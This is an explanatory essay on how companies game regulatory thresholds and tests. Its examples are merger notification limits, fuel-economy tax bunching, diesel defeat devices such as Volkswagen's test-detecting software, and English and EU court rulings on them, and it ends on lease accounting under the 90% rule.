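A company far below a limit can take advantage of it without changing anything. In 2001 Congress sharply raised the deal size above which companies must notify the government of a merger, which had been about $10 million to $15 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared mergers before and after the change. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. A company could now buy a rival for $20 million without notifying the government, and had no reason to lower the price to stay under the limit. A count of deals just below the new limit would miss such a deal.

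Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), also criticises the data used in studies of this kind, including an earlier version of the paper by Kepler and colleagues. Researchers can plot a merger only if its value is public, and 59.7% of the more than 123,000 American mergers in Wollmann's sample, from 1994 to 2011, had no public value. Earlier studies had left these deals out, in effect assuming they were too small to matter. Yet after 2001 their number rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with published values. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could draw the agencies' attention to an exempt merger, so at least some firms probably withheld the values deliberately.

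Wollmann recovered some of the missing values from company accounts. If a buyer reports spending $60 million on two acquisitions in a year and has announced a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the hidden deals were worth between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required notification for most of them. Wollmann estimates that exempt mergers between competitors affected $658 billion of output, and that deals with undisclosed values accounted for $385 billion of that.

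This criticism shows that the 40% excess is a poor guide to total avoidance, but it doesn't refute the excess itself. Kepler and colleagues had already written that they had probably underestimated the problem, though for a different reason. They expected companies to behave the same way around other filing limits.

Counting products near the line can also miss those that firms move into another category. When the Gas Guzzler Tax reached cars rated at about 20 mpg in 1985, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg dropped sharply, while the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee reads this as a sign that companies had designed some vehicles to qualify as trucks. A vehicle reclassified as a truck can keep its old rating, so it never appears in the cluster at 22.5 mpg.

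Bunching studies can also miss how firms respond to a rule that changes gradually with weight. Japan's fuel-economy standards for 2030 replace the weight steps with a continuous line (International Council on Clean Transportation [ICCT], 2019). This removes the large reward for adding the last few kilograms needed to reach the next step. But as long as heavier cars have easier targets, a company still gains a little from every kilogram it adds, and a bunching study could find nothing even if every car had become heavier.

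### How far to trust the curve

The most basic objection to bunching estimates is that the measured excess depends on the counterfactual curve, and a researcher can choose among many curves. Ito and Sallee report that their results barely changed when they used polynomials from third to eleventh degree. This addresses the choice of curve but not the assumption that the distribution would be smooth without the limits. Cars might cluster at certain weights for other reasons, such as shared parts.

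Comparisons that don't rely on a curve, such as the exempt trucks and hotels and the peaks that moved when the rules changed, are better evidence, and they make it very hard to deny that thresholds cause bunching. They are much weaker evidence of how many firms responded or how far each one moved, and any estimate of the cost needs both.

Researchers need evidence other than a count to learn what firms did to their products. Sallee and Slemrod believe that carmakers physically altered their cars, because former industry employees and EPA officials told them so. They also cite press reports, including one from 2009 that Nissan planned to adjust certain models to qualify for a new American trade-in subsidy. This is decent evidence that such changes happen, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much fuel they save outside the laboratory.

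## Road tests and code analysis: how emissions cheating was found

A laboratory rating doesn't measure what a car emits on the road, so researchers have driven cars with measuring instruments attached and have read the software that runs their engines. Most of this work concerns diesel engines and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and aggravate asthma.

An engine's computer can recognise the official test because regulators fix it in advance and publish it. For city driving, American regulators use the FTP-75 cycle, which sets the car's speed at every moment for 1,877 seconds and 11.04 miles. Publication lets any laboratory repeat the test and holds all manufacturers to the same conditions. But as Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* (2017), a manufacturer that knows the exact conditions can also program a car to behave differently under them. Other clues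 are that the car's wheels turn on the dynamometer while its steering wheel stays still, and that the test lasts only about half an hour.

Software that detects emissions tests doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it never mistakes a test for an ordinary trip, which would make the car fail. The opposite mistake only makes the car run clean for a while, so the software can treat every trip as a test until something rules that out. In Cadillacs that General Motors built from 1991 to 1995, switching on the air conditioning ruled it out, because testers at the time left it off. The engine then ran on a richer fuel mixture, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

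### What it costs to control NOx

Diesel manufacturers have an ongoing reason to switch emission controls off, because each of the main ways to cut NOx has a drawback for the maker or the buyer. The table draws on Contag and colleagues' account.

| Method | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine's air intake | More soot |
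| NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then clears it with 2 to 10 seconds of extra fuel | More fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | Sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, where a catalyst breaks down the NOx | A more complex system and a tank to carry and refill |

Extra soot is a problem because it wears out the car's soot filter. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the rules required 120,000.

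In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that engineers at its subsidiary Audi had programmed larger diesel cars to inject less urea on the road than in the test. A full dose would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, and more frequent garage visits.

### The truck engines of 1998

In October 1998 seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to settle claims that they had fitted defeat devices to 1.3 million engines. EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* reports that the engines emitted up to three times the permitted NOx and puts the total cost to the companies at more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties.

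Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the official test imitated stop-and-go city driving, while trucks do much of their work on highways. At highway speed, the engine's computer switched to settings that saved fuel but produced more NOx. CBS News' *Diesel Engine Makers To Pay $1B* cited a government estimate that more than a million such trucks were releasing an extra 1.3 million tons of NOx in 1998.

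The EPA found the problem partly by luck. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's Office of Mobile Sources, recalled in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that one company's engine failed an emissions test in 1997, so the company had to let the agency examine it. Unusually rigorous laboratory tests found far too much pollution. At about the same time, the agency began to use "rovers", devices that measure a truck's emissions on the road. Its officials realised that the practice was common when they spoke to other manufacturers.

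The manufacturers denied that they had designed the engines to get round the rules, and said the EPA had known about the design for years and had approved the test procedures, which Oge disputed. Their decision to settle is weak evidence against them, because they needed a new EPA certificate every year to go on selling engines. A vice president at Mack complained that the agency had "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold certification for 1999. The evidence that the engines emitted extra NOx on the highway is much stronger than the evidence about what the companies intended.

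The penalty came to about $64 an engine, and the whole settlement cost roughly $770 an engine. Even the total is modest for an engine that may have saved its owner fuel over hundreds of thousands of miles.

### Three diesels in California

Sixteen years later, a small road study led to the discovery of Volkswagen's software. The ICCT, a non-governmental research group, asked engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in the United States. In a presentation, Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, recalls that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, which paid for three cars. Thiruvengadam adds that "serendipity played a major role".

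*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three diesel vehicles, labelled A, B and C, without naming their makers. A and B had the same engine, but A had a NOx trap and B used urea. C was much heavier and also used urea. The engineers fitted each vehicle with a portable instrument that sampled the exhaust and measured its flow. They then drove set routes on highways, in city centres and up and down a mountain road near Los Angeles. A and B also underwent the official test in the California regulator's laboratory.

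The American limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. The table divides each car's average reading by that limit, so 1 means exactly at the limit.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles area | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
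| Central San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues ruled out most of the ordinary explanations for the road results. When they ran the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment on Vehicle B, it recorded 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory recorded 0.018, so it was not reading high. A scan of each car's computer found no faults, and Vehicles A and B had both passed the official test comfortably. Cold engines emit more NOx, but all the set routes began with a warm engine, which should have lowered the road results.

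A diesel car also periodically burns off the soot in its filter, which raises NOx emissions. Vehicle A did this during one of its two highway runs, and that run also took place in rush-hour traffic. The car emitted 0.81 grams of NOx per kilometre on that run and 0.41 on the other, which was still more than nine times the limit.

Hard driving is a more plausible explanation because the official cycle is gentle, but it is unlikely to explain Vehicle B's NOx emissions in city traffic, which exceeded the limit nineteenfold. On US06, a faster and more aggressive laboratory cycle, the same car's NOx was about 97% below the limit, so something other than the driving seems to have changed on the road. This argument doesn't apply to Vehicle A, which was 58% over the limit on US06.

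Vehicle C used urea, as B did, and came close to the limit everywhere except on the mountain road, which suggests that the technology was capable of much better results than B's. Still, Thompson and colleagues accused nobody. They suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst, or that its maker had set it to save urea so that drivers could go longer between refills. On a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches under cruise control. An engineering weakness could explain this pattern about as well as cheating could. The researchers also warned that three vehicles could not support conclusions about diesel cars in general.

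This kind of gap was already known in Europe. European governments had been uneasy about diesel emissions since 2011, according to the University of Michigan's account of the scandal. ICCT (2014) assembled road data on 15 recent diesel cars later that year, and most of the European measurements came from members of the working group that was helping the European Commission write new test rules. People close to the regulators therefore already had evidence that diesels polluted more on the road than in lab tests, but it hadn't led anyone to a defeat device.

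### How Volkswagen came to admit it

Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens. The following account comes from the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement, which Volkswagen accepted as true. Employees learned of the results in about March 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, then worked with the EPA to repeat the tests and ask increasingly detailed questions, which Volkswagen set up a task force to answer. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs without disclosing the real cause.

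The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, at a meeting in El Monte, California, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. A supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September.

The EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the notice covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008. Their software turned on full emission controls only during the official test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A second notice, on 2 November, concerned the larger engines that Audi had developed. Volkswagen denied the new allegations the same day, but on 19 November Audi's representatives conceded that one undisclosed function in those engines was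 a defeat device under American law. In total, Volkswagen had fitted such software to about 585,000 vehicles in the United States.

Regulators learned from the road tests that something was wrong, and they got the explanation because they had the power to refuse a certificate. The 1998 manufacturers had settled under the same pressure. Volkswagen sold these cars for about six years before a $69,000 study by outsiders exposed them, so its engineers may have thought detection was very unlikely. Regulators have since looked harder. In January 2024, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) reported that Cummins, one of the seven companies from 1998, had agreed to a $1.675 billion settlement over software in Ram pickup trucks. The EPA said it found the software through testing it began after the Volkswagen case.

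### Reading the engine's software

Contag and colleagues studied a control unit that Bosch, a German parts supplier, had sold to Volkswagen and other carmakers, to find out exactly how the cars recognised a test. Bosch wrote the software, and each carmaker chose the numerical settings for its models. The researchers obtained Bosch's technical documents from websites where car enthusiasts trade them. They also collected firmware images, which are complete copies of the software in a control unit, many of them from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They couldn't be certain that the traded documents were genuine, but the relevant parts matched the code.

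The test detector has a harmless-sounding name, "acoustic condition". When the engine starts, the software checks a few readings such as oil temperature, which must be between −50 and 140 °C, so practically any car passes. It then tracks the distance travelled and the time elapsed. The firmware stores several pairs of curves, and each pair gives the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular official test. Once the car's distance has fallen outside every pair, the software rules out a test and switches to its road settings. These alter the fuel injection and can reduce how much exhaust the engine recirculates.

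Documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no such curves. Those from 2007 have five pairs, those from 2009 have seven, and some later firmware has ten. A few firmware images from December 2014 also check the steering. For certain profiles, they rule out a test if the wheel is turned more than 20 degrees for over a second.

To search more widely, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff. All this firmware contains a routine that looks up a value on a stored curve. CurveDiff finds places where the software uses the routine twice for the same moment but with different curves, and then checks whether a third value lies between the two results. Finally, it compares the curves with the published test cycles, ignoring the last tenth of each test because some detectors stopped early. A close match is very hard to explain innocently, since a car doesn't need the distance profile of a government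 test in everyday driving.

CurveDiff completed its analysis of 924 of 963 firmware images. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924, or 44%, and 333 of those had at least one test profile switched on. In at least 268 images the detector was connected to exhaust recirculation, and in 247 of these the stored settings for test and road differed. The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average, while a single FTP-75 run on a dynamometer takes half an hour.

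The search covered Volkswagen Group firmware and looked for a device that Volkswagen was already known to use, so the 44% does not estimate how common cheating was among carmakers. One car model can also account for many images. The presence of the code does not measure pollution either. Images dated September 2016, a year after the company's admission, still contained recognisable test profiles, but only measuring the exhaust could show whether the profiles still affected emissions.

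CurveDiff would also miss a simpler kind of defeat device, which the researchers found by hand in the diesel Fiat 500X. The car's software had two sets of rules for clearing the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving" in Bosch's document. The first set could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, long enough to cover the European test. After that, the trap filled up and the car cleared it less often. In February 2016, a German environmental group alleged that the car exceeded the limits. A week earlier, Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may be literally true, since a timer runs the same way whether or not the car is being tested. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues wrote their paper.

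Investigators without access to the code can learn a lot by changing the test. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for doing this and illustrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. If a car stays clean on the official cycle but its NOx jumps when the same cycle starts half an hour later, the driving can't be the reason. Such tests come close to exposing the mechanism, but only if the testers think to vary whatever the software monitors.

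### Tuning for the test

A car can do better in the laboratory without cheating. A manufacturer may choose engine settings that work best at the speeds in the official cycle, and anyone who drives at those speeds gets the same benefit. With Volkswagen's software, two identical stretches of driving could produce different emissions depending on whether the software classified the drive as a test. The 1998 engines are harder to classify. They changed their settings at highway speed, which any driver could reach, but the test hardly covered highway driving and the EPA said nobody had told it about the change.

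After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan's account, about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Most of these carmakers did not hide what their software did, but claimed that the law allowed it, for example to protect the engine. The courts later had to decide how far that exemption went.

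For carbon dioxide (CO₂), lawful tuning was probably a larger part of the problem than cheating. The European Union set each carmaker a target for the average CO₂ rating of its new cars, and the old test procedure gave carmakers plenty of cheap ways to lower a rating. For instance, a carmaker could begin the test with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one.

The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* series compares cars' official ratings with the fuel that drivers actually use. In 2001 cars emitted about 8% more CO₂ on the road than their ratings suggested, and by 2017 the gap had reached 39%. Over the same period the average official rating of new cars fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adjusting those ratings for the gaps suggests that emissions on the road fell only from roughly 184 to 165 grams per kilometre.

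| | 2001 | 2017 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rating (g/km) | 170 | 119 | 51 |
| Estimated emissions on the road (g/km) | 184 | 165 | 19 |

On these figures, a little over a third of the apparent improvement reached the road. Air conditioning, cold weather and fast driving contribute to the gap in any one year, but drivers are unlikely to have changed their habits enough to make it almost five times as large. Honest technology can also widen the gap. A system that stops the engine at traffic lights saves more fuel in a test cycle with a lot of idling than it does for a motorway commuter. The missing two-thirds is therefore an upper estimate of what carmakers gained by exploiting the test, and it can't be divided into lawful and unlawful parts without knowing what each carmaker did.

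Two economic studies connect the gap to the regulation. Reynaert's study of the European standards found that carmakers lowered their ratings through new technology and by gaming the test, and hardly at all by selling smaller cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) used fuel-card records from Dutch drivers and found that gaming rose steeply once the standards were in place. It also argues that car buyers may have benefited overall. Gaming is cheaper than real improvement, and if competition passes the saving on, lower car prices can outweigh the cost of the unexpected extra fuel. The extra CO₂ still harms everyone else.

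Cigarette makers faced a similar test decades earlier. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission had cigarettes rated for tar and nicotine by a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke and recorded less tar. Smokers who wanted their usual nicotine took bigger or more frequent puffs, and many covered the holes with their lips or fingers. The filters contained no software and worked the same way in the test as in normal use. They lowered the readings because the machine didn't adjust its puffs or cover the holes as smokers did. In 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that these design changes had benefited public health, and the commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008.

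### Evidence of intent

Road tests and code analysis can establish that a car pollutes more than its rating suggests, and how. In the Volkswagen case, the evidence that people meant to deceive the regulator came from emails and witnesses. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that the acoustic function, which they had borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American project. That November, engineers explained the software to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2015, shortly before and after the company's admission, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. The truck-engine makers of 1998 made no comparable admission, so some of them may have believed that the EPA had accepted their designs.

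According to the plea agreement, the steering-wheel check began as a response to hardware failures, at least in the American cars. In 2012 parts of their exhaust systems had begun to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, running cleaner than the hardware could stand. They added the check so that the software would recognise a real test more reliably and leave the controls off the rest of the time. A supervisor approved it in about April 2013, almost a year before Volkswagen heard of the West Virginia results. The company later installed it in customers' cars during routine maintenance and told the owners it was an improvement. Contag and colleagues thought it noteworthy that the check appeared in firmware from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating, and without the plea agreement a reader might reasonably take it for an attempt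 to hide the device better.

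## Court rulings: when tuning for a test becomes a defeat device

Many carmakers claimed that the law allowed diesels to control NOx less well outside the test. Whether they were right depends on the legal definition of a defeat device. The European Union's Court of Justice and the English High Court have interpreted that definition very differently.

### The definition and its exceptions

In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the High Court judge Cockerill (2026) traces the definition of a defeat device to American law. The US rule covers any element of design that senses temperature, engine speed or another parameter to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls, if this makes the controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. A device is still lawful if the vehicle needs it for protection against damage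 or accident, if it does no more than starting the engine requires, or if the official test already substantially covers the conditions in which it works.

The EU adopted almost the same wording in 1998 and kept it in Regulation 715/2007, which governed the diesel cars in these disputes. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device, and Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions. The main difference is in the first exception, which in Europe covers devices for protecting the engine, rather than the vehicle, against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle".

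Much of the definition describes ordinary engineering, because modern diesels routinely sense temperature and adjust their emission controls in response. It is unclear whether "for the purpose of" refers merely to adjusting the controls or to deceiving the test, and which driving conditions count as normal. After the Volkswagen scandal, a German government inquiry complained that the wording did not help officials tell lawful devices from unlawful ones. Unlike the NOx limit, which is a bright-line rule, the ban on defeat devices is a standard, and judges were still interpreting it 19 years after the EU passed the regulation.

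The history of the ban doesn't settle its meaning either. Lange, the member of the European Parliament who proposed it, said in 2016 that carmakers had learned to recognise the test cycle, and gave American truck engines as an example. His account suggests the ban was aimed at cheating the test, but the truck engines changed their settings at highway speed whether or not they were being tested, which suggests a broader ban. Lange's report dates from March 1997, more than a year before the truck manufacturers settled, so his recollection may be unreliable.

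All sides in the English case agreed that the NOx limits applied only in the official test. For ordinary cars, the limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6. The test took place in a laboratory at 20 to 30 °C and lasted just under 20 minutes. Carmakers had no duty to go below the limit or to cut emissions as far as technology allowed. A car was therefore not unlawful just because it emitted several times the limit on the road, and its owner had to show that it contained a defeat device.

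### The EU Court's rulings

The EU Court first interpreted the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in a French criminal case called *CLCV*. The carmaker was anonymous, but Cockerill infers from the facts that the cars were essentially the Volkswagens at the centre of the scandal. Their software detected the approval test and opened the exhaust-recirculation valve wider during it. An expert estimated that if the valve had worked the same way in traffic, the cars would have emitted about 50% less NOx, but probably about 5% more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide.

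The court held that a device is a defeat device if it detects any parameter of the approval procedure in order to improve emission control during that procedure, even if the improvement also occurs occasionally in normal driving. It reasoned that the regulation aims to reduce NOx in real use, and that a device that secures compliance only during approval would undermine the duty to limit emissions effectively on the road.

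The court also interpreted the exceptions strictly. Carmakers could not justify a device by arguing that it slowed engine clogging or ageing, which are foreseeable results of normal driving. Accepting that excuse would have left the ban with little effect. The only acceptable reason was an immediate risk of damage that created a specific hazard during driving.

In 2022 the court applied the ban to software that did not detect tests. *GSMB Invest* concerned a Volkswagen with a thermal window, a temperature range outside which the software reduces emission control. Exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The court held that the window was a defeat device because normal use means real driving conditions as they usually are in the EU, which include temperatures below 15 °C.

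Volkswagen argued that the window protected the car, but the court ruled that the recirculation valve, its cooler and the soot filter are not part of the engine. Protecting them could justify the window only if their failure would create an immediate and serious driving hazard that no other technical solution could have prevented when regulators approved the car. Even then, a device that operated for most of the year under normal conditions could not qualify. In another ruling that year, the court held that a device that cut recirculation by even 15% was a defeat device, and that avoiding expensive research or more frequent maintenance did not justify using one.

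The thermal-window rulings depend on what the software does in normal driving, so an owner doesn't have to prove what the engineers intended. A German administrative court held explicitly in January 2024 that the word "purpose" in the definition of a defeat device does not refer to anyone's state of mind.

### The High Court's narrower reading

The High Court gave its judgment, 2026 EWHC 1753 (KB), on 10 July 2026. About 1.6 million claimants had sued many carmakers, and the trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged roughly 40 defeat devices in these vehicles, though none was the same as Volkswagen's.

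The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), gives the court's definition of a defeat device. The device must sense one or more parameters of the test, or the test's boundary, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better under test than in other driving. It must also be intended to make the controls work differently when it senses a test. The claimants could not win just by showing that the controls were less effective outside test conditions.

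Since Brexit, English judges may choose whether to follow EU Court rulings made after the transition period. The 2020 ruling came days before that period ended, so it was binding, but Cockerill held that it did not settle the issue. The French court had asked about a device that detects the test in order to obtain approval, so the answer did not determine whether devices without that purpose are lawful.

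Cockerill refused to follow *GSMB Invest* partly because the EU Court had only limited evidence about a single type of engine. The judge also identified more specific faults:

- The national court had wrongly told the EU Court that diesels must pass a cold test at −7 °C. That test did not apply to diesels and did not measure NOx.
- The parties had agreed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres were normal, so the EU Court did not have to examine either point.
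- The EU Court had treated the emission limits as if they applied outside the test.

The cold-test mistake is real, but the EU Court used the test only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. The agreement about temperature probably made little difference. In a later judgment in the same litigation, the remedies judge, Constable (2026), reports that Cockerill put normal driving temperatures at 3 to 30 °C, so a window that closes at 15 °C would fail on those figures too. The agreement about altitude mattered more, because Cockerill's upper limit was about 600 metres. The third criticism is stronger, although a ban on weakening emission controls can still apply where no numerical limit does.

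The text gives some support to each side. The third exception allows a device if the test substantially covers the conditions in which it operates, and Cockerill notes that this makes sense only if the ban extends to designs that operate outside the test. But the claimants' reading would have outlawed even a momentary cut in recirculation of a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C. Cockerill thought it would have made all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels unlawful. Some carmakers' arguments were almost as extreme in the other direction, and would have let them do practically anything as long as the car passed the test.

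The High Court rejected most of the allegations but made adverse findings on a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a "split-injection" strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars.

According to the High Court, most of the allegations would have failed even under a wider definition, but the claimants would have established defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. Constable puts the number established at 1 of 10 alleged devices for Mercedes, 3 of 6 for Peugeot-Citroën, 4 of 8 for Renault and 4 of 8 for Nissan, but gives no figure for Ford, so the two accounts don't fully agree.

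The claimants' case was difficult in large part because they would have had to prove that each device made the controls less effective. For several devices, no test isolated the effect on NOx, and some devices did not switch on in any test.

### Three designs under both readings

The table applies both readings to three designs.

| Design | EU Court's reading | High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
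| Timer that cuts recirculation after 22 minutes | Caught | Caught if its length shows that the maker matched it to the test |
| Thermal window that cuts recirculation below 15 °C | Caught, unless it prevents an immediate driving hazard | Not caught without proof that the maker meant it to respond to the test |
| Mercedes coolant setting | Doubtful, because it made no material difference to NOx in the test | Caught |

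The timer is based on a report, mentioned by Cockerill, that another carmaker's software cut recirculation after 22 minutes, about two minutes longer than the test. Under the EU Court's reading, such a timer is a defeat device because trips of more than 22 minutes are normal driving. That holds even if, as the maker could argue, the timer treats every trip alike and many trips are short. It is probably a defeat device under the High Court's reading too, because it is hard to think of an engineering reason for choosing 22 minutes.

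Thermal windows are harder to judge because engines need to recirculate less exhaust in the cold. Cold air makes diesel fuel harder to ignite, and returning exhaust to the engine can make combustion unstable. The dispute is about the temperature at which the reduction should start and how steep it should be. Under the High Court's reading, a window is lawful if the car behaves the same way at a given temperature whether or not anyone is testing it. The window could still count as a "boundary device" if the maker chose its temperature limits to recognise test conditions.

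Some of the temperature windows began suspiciously close to the lowest temperature in the official test. The claimants listed the original settings of 18 sample cars, and in seven of them the window began between 17 and 19 °C, while the air entering the engine during the test is never colder than about 17 °C. This resembles the bunching of cars just above a tax line, although the manufacturers did not all measure temperature in the same place.

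The choice of 17 °C may be innocent, because engineers tune an engine for test conditions first and then work outwards. But other cars in the list had windows that began at 3, 5 or 10 °C, so cold weather did not force every maker to stop at 17 °C. Peugeot-Citroën later updated the software on two models to lower the start of the window from 17–19 °C to 7–9 °C, and then to around freezing. The company may have learned in the meantime that the engines could tolerate the lower settings, but the original setting was evidently not a fixed physical limit.

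A carmaker can use coolant temperature as a timer during the official test, without using the engine's clock. Every car starts the test within a narrow temperature range and then drives the same pattern, so its coolant reaches a given temperature at a predictable time.

In the Mercedes engine, a wax thermostat normally keeps coolant away from the radiator until the coolant reaches 95 °C. The claimants said Mercedes's software held the coolant at an artificially low temperature, which reduced the NOx leaving the engine and delayed cuts in exhaust gas recirculation. The function operated only when the air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure were within set ranges. A timer then kept it running for slightly longer than the test.

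Yet when laboratory staff disabled the Mercedes device and repeated the official cycle, NOx emissions did not change materially. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports the judge's finding that the device did not reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls. It was unlawful because of its purpose. It would probably have been lawful under a reading that requires a real loss of emission control, although the EU Court's 2020 ruling might still prohibit it if Mercedes designed it to improve the test result.

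The High Court therefore ruled against a device with no material effect on NOx in the test, and allowed thermal windows that could reduce or switch off exhaust gas recirculation on cold days. These rulings are consistent if the ban exists to protect the integrity of the test, but much less satisfactory if the aim is cleaner air, because even a test run honestly at 20 to 30 °C gives little information about a car's emissions in winter.

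### How a court infers intent

Volkswagen's engineers left emails showing their intent, but the High Court had no such evidence against Mercedes, which called no factual witnesses. Constable reports that Cockerill relied instead on how the coolant device worked, the lack of a credible explanation from Mercedes's engineering expert, the limited documents and the German approval authority's findings. Mercedes had also removed the device through a software update, which the official summary dates to December 2015.

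The Peugeot-Citroën finding shows that a device can have a legitimate main purpose and still be unlawful. Split injection divides the main dose of fuel in two, and Cockerill found that its primary purpose was to reduce combustion noise and soot. But the software used it only when seven conditions were met, and these coincided with the most demanding part of the test's motorway section. A timer also limited its use. In road tests across all the vehicles, split injection ran for only one second. Cockerill concluded that the way it worked gave "optimum benefits" in the official test.

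In both cases the court inferred intent largely from how closely the software fitted the test, so a carmaker can't protect itself just by keeping incriminating plans out of its emails. But this approach makes a broad thermal window with a plausible engineering reason much safer legally than a precise timer, even if the window causes more pollution.

### Appeals and remedies

On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they would have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). In July the law firm Clifford Chance had reported in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) that Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings against them. The July ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 claims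 against carmakers whose vehicles were not in the trial.

The High Court held that buyers can sue a carmaker for breaching the regulation, but what they can recover is a separate question. In August Constable allowed a remedies trial against Mercedes to start on 26 October 2026 and paused the proceedings against the other lead manufacturers.

One of the three sample claimants paid £20,746 for a Mercedes and is claiming £8,140. The calculation gives equal weight to three possible outcomes: a repair that might affect performance, no repair but continued use of the car, and a ban from the road. Without the third outcome, the claim would fall to about £3,800. Mercedes argues that the court should look instead at what buyers paid for diesels once the risks were known. Constable expects that a full remedies trial could follow in 2028, at a cost of about £45 million, if the Court of Appeal adopts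 a wider definition and the Mercedes trial does not lead to a settlement first.

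## Financial reporting: case records, experiments and surveys

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a single day. Lenders and investors use it to judge whether the company has borrowed too much, so managers often want to keep debts off it. They can do this by rewriting contracts, which costs far less than redesigning an engine. For decades, American accounting practice included exact percentages that managers could aim for. Accounting researchers have tested whether people report more honestly under a precise rule or a vague one, a question the diesel litigation could not settle.

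### Leases just under 90%

In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, decided that some leases are really purchases. A company that rents a machine for most of its working life, and pays nearly its full price in rent, has in effect bought it with a loan. The FASB therefore required the company to show both the machine and the debt on its balance sheet if the lease met any one of four tests:

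- The company will own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company can buy the asset later at a bargain price.
- The lease lasts for at least 75% of the asset's estimated life.
- The payments have a present value of at least 90% of the asset's value.

Accountants called such a lease a capital lease. Every other lease was an operating lease, and the company recorded the rent as an expense each year. It disclosed the future payments in the notes to its accounts, but its balance sheet showed no debt for them.

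Suppose a company leases a $1,000,000 machine with an eight-year life for five years. That is 62.5% of the machine's life, so the lease stays under the 75% line. The payments test uses present value, which gives later payments less weight because money in hand can earn interest. At 8%, five payments made at the end of each year have a present value of

rent × (1 − 1/1.08⁵) / 0.08 ≈ rent × 3.993

| Annual rent | Present value | Share of the machine's value | Debt on the balance sheet |
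|---|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | $898,360 | 89.8% | None |
| $226,000 | $902,352 | 90.2% | $902,352 |

An extra $1,000 a year costs the company about $4,000 in today's money and adds about $0.9 million to its reported debt.

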